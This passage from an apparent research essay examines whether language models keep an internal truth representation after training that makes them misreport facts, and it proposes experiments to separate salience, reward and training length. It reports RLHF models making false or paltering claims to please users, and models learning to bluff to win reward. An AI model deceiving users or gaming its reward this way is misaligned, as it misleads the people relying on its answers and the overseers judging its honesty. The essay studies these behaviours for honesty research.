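| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Cramér's V summarises how strongly the claims depend on the information. For *n* answers in a table whose smaller dimension is *k*, it is

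*V* = √[χ² / (*n*(*k* − 1))],

where χ² measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect if the claims had nothing to do with the information. A value of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Here *k* is 3, and χ²/*n* is about 0.66 before training and 0.145 afterwards, so *V* falls from 0.575 to 0.269.

The three rows still differ a lot after training, so the model had not lost the information. It claimed that the feature was absent 25.8% of the time when its information indicated this, but only 1.2% of the time when its information indicated the opposite. However, the facts influenced its answers much less than before training.

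Liang and colleagues also asked about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and treated the probability of the model's answer as its belief. They found that the model's claims had diverged from these beliefs more than the beliefs had diverged from the facts. They describe the model as becoming "uncommitted to reporting" the truth. This is decent evidence that the model's reporting changed, though the multiple-choice answer is another output, which RLHF could also distort. The task was also easy in one respect, because the prompt contained the relevant fact, so the model didn't have to recall it from pretraining.

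*V* doesn't measure every way of misleading someone. Paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) also became more common, and its estimated harm to users' decisions nearly doubled.

### The truth feature after training

Probes test more directly whether training removes a truth feature. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two versions trained further. The base model's truth direction was very similar to those of the later versions, and a probe trained on the base model worked almost as well on the later versions as probes trained on them.

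Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that a truth feature survived even in a model that had learned to give false answers. Each problem in their main experiment listed some facts and rules and asked whether a goal followed from them. The model got a reward *b* for answering that the goal followed, even without a valid proof. For answering that it didn't, the model got a reward *r* only if it also correctly listed everything that did follow. Falsely answering that the goal followed, which the researchers call a bluff, therefore guaranteed a reward. When training made the model bluff on nearly all the problems where the goal didn't follow, a linear probe fitted before training could still read the right answer.

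Other training does alter the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues compared directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Persona fine-tuning caused no comparable change. In the misaligned models, false statements still moved towards "true" when the researchers scored them with the original direction. A change in a model's answers can therefore come with a change in how it represents the facts, and researchers need to check for this each time.

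### Three explanations for the same result

If a fine-tuned student repeats its supervisor's errors even though it still has a truth feature, there are at least three possible explanations. The supervisor's view may have been more salient than the truth from the start, the labels may have strongly rewarded that view, or training may have gone on long enough for the student to find a rule that the labels rewarded only slightly.

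The earlier calculation with nats makes the difference clear. For an ideal learner,

truth's final lead = initial lead − (evidence per label for the supervisor rule × number of labels).

Each explanation concerns a different term on the right. The figures below are invented.

| Explanation | Truth's initial lead | Evidence per label | Labels | Truth's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's view was more salient | −20 nats | 0 | 1,000 | −20 nats |
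| The labels strongly rewarded it | +20 nats | 0.8 nats | 50 | −20 nats |
| Training ran long enough to find it | +20 nats | 0.04 nats | 1,000 | −20 nats |

The three students end up the same, so testing only the final model can't distinguish these explanations. The explanations can also be true together. In particular, the second and third differ only in how quickly the evidence builds up.

*Machine Bullshit* shows how hard it is to tell after training whether salience or the reward explains a model's behaviour. Before RLHF, when a feature was absent, Llama 3 8B claimed it was present only 11.8% of the time. Pleasing the user therefore wasn't its default, which counts against salience as the whole explanation. The reward is an obvious candidate, because users who could see only the price couldn't penalise false claims in their ratings. But the before-and-after comparison doesn't show how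 quickly the model changed, or whether a reward that favoured good news less strongly would eventually have had the same effect.

### Designs that could tell them apart

To isolate salience, researchers can fine-tune a model on labels that match both the truth and the supervisor's judgment, then test it where the two disagree. The labels then provide no evidence for one rule over the other. Clymer and colleagues come near this design, but they tested general personas. A direct test would train the model on statements that a particular supervisor judges correctly and test it on that supervisor's misconceptions. The model must know the right answers in both sets.

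To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers should start from the same model, train for the same time and change only the labels. They could vary the share of misconceptions, as Lovering and colleagues varied their separating examples, or replace systematic errors with the same number of random ones, as Burns and colleagues did with model supervisors. For the shopping assistant, they could let some users check the product before rating the reply. If false claims became common only when users couldn't check, the reward would be the cause.

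Bottman and Oblomkov ran a particularly well-controlled comparison of this kind. Their starting model gave a correct list in 77% of its attempts, so with *r* = 1, an honest attempt earned 0.77 on average. They set *b* slightly higher, at about 0.81. Some runs rewarded an honest attempt only if a program confirmed the list, while others rewarded it at random 77% of the time. Both rewards had the same expected value at first, but only the program-checked reward rose as the model got better at making lists. All four runs with the checking program fell towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68 to 85% honest, while all four with random rewards collapsed. Salience and training time can't explain this difference, because both were the same in the two groups.

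Those runs also show why researchers need to test the student throughout training. A single test during the dip would have suggested that the checked models had permanently learned to bluff. If a student trained on a supervisor's labels first corrected the misconceptions and later repeated them, that would support the third explanation. If it repeated them from the first few labels, that would point to salience, or to labels that strongly favour the supervisor. Repeating the run with fewer misconceptions would help tell those two apart.

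Researchers could adapt Yang and Park's method to change the salience of truth while keeping the labels and the length of training fixed. They could train a base model to match the activations of another model in which truth is easier to extract, then fine-tune both this model and the original base model on the same supervisor's labels. If the altered model copied fewer misconceptions, that would be causal evidence that salience matters for truth in particular. They would also need a control trained to match an unrelated representation, since the extra training might itself have effects.

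All of these designs require measuring the two features separately, which is impossible using only statements the supervisor judges correctly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes trained on data where a model's prescribed answer is always the true one. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on such data are the same probe. When it is tested on data where the two answers are opposites, its AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to one, so 0.1 for truth means 0.9 for the prescribed answer. The low score doesn't mean that the truth has disappeared from the activations. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to train a new probe on a balanced set that includes the supervisor's mistakes, as in the barista stories.
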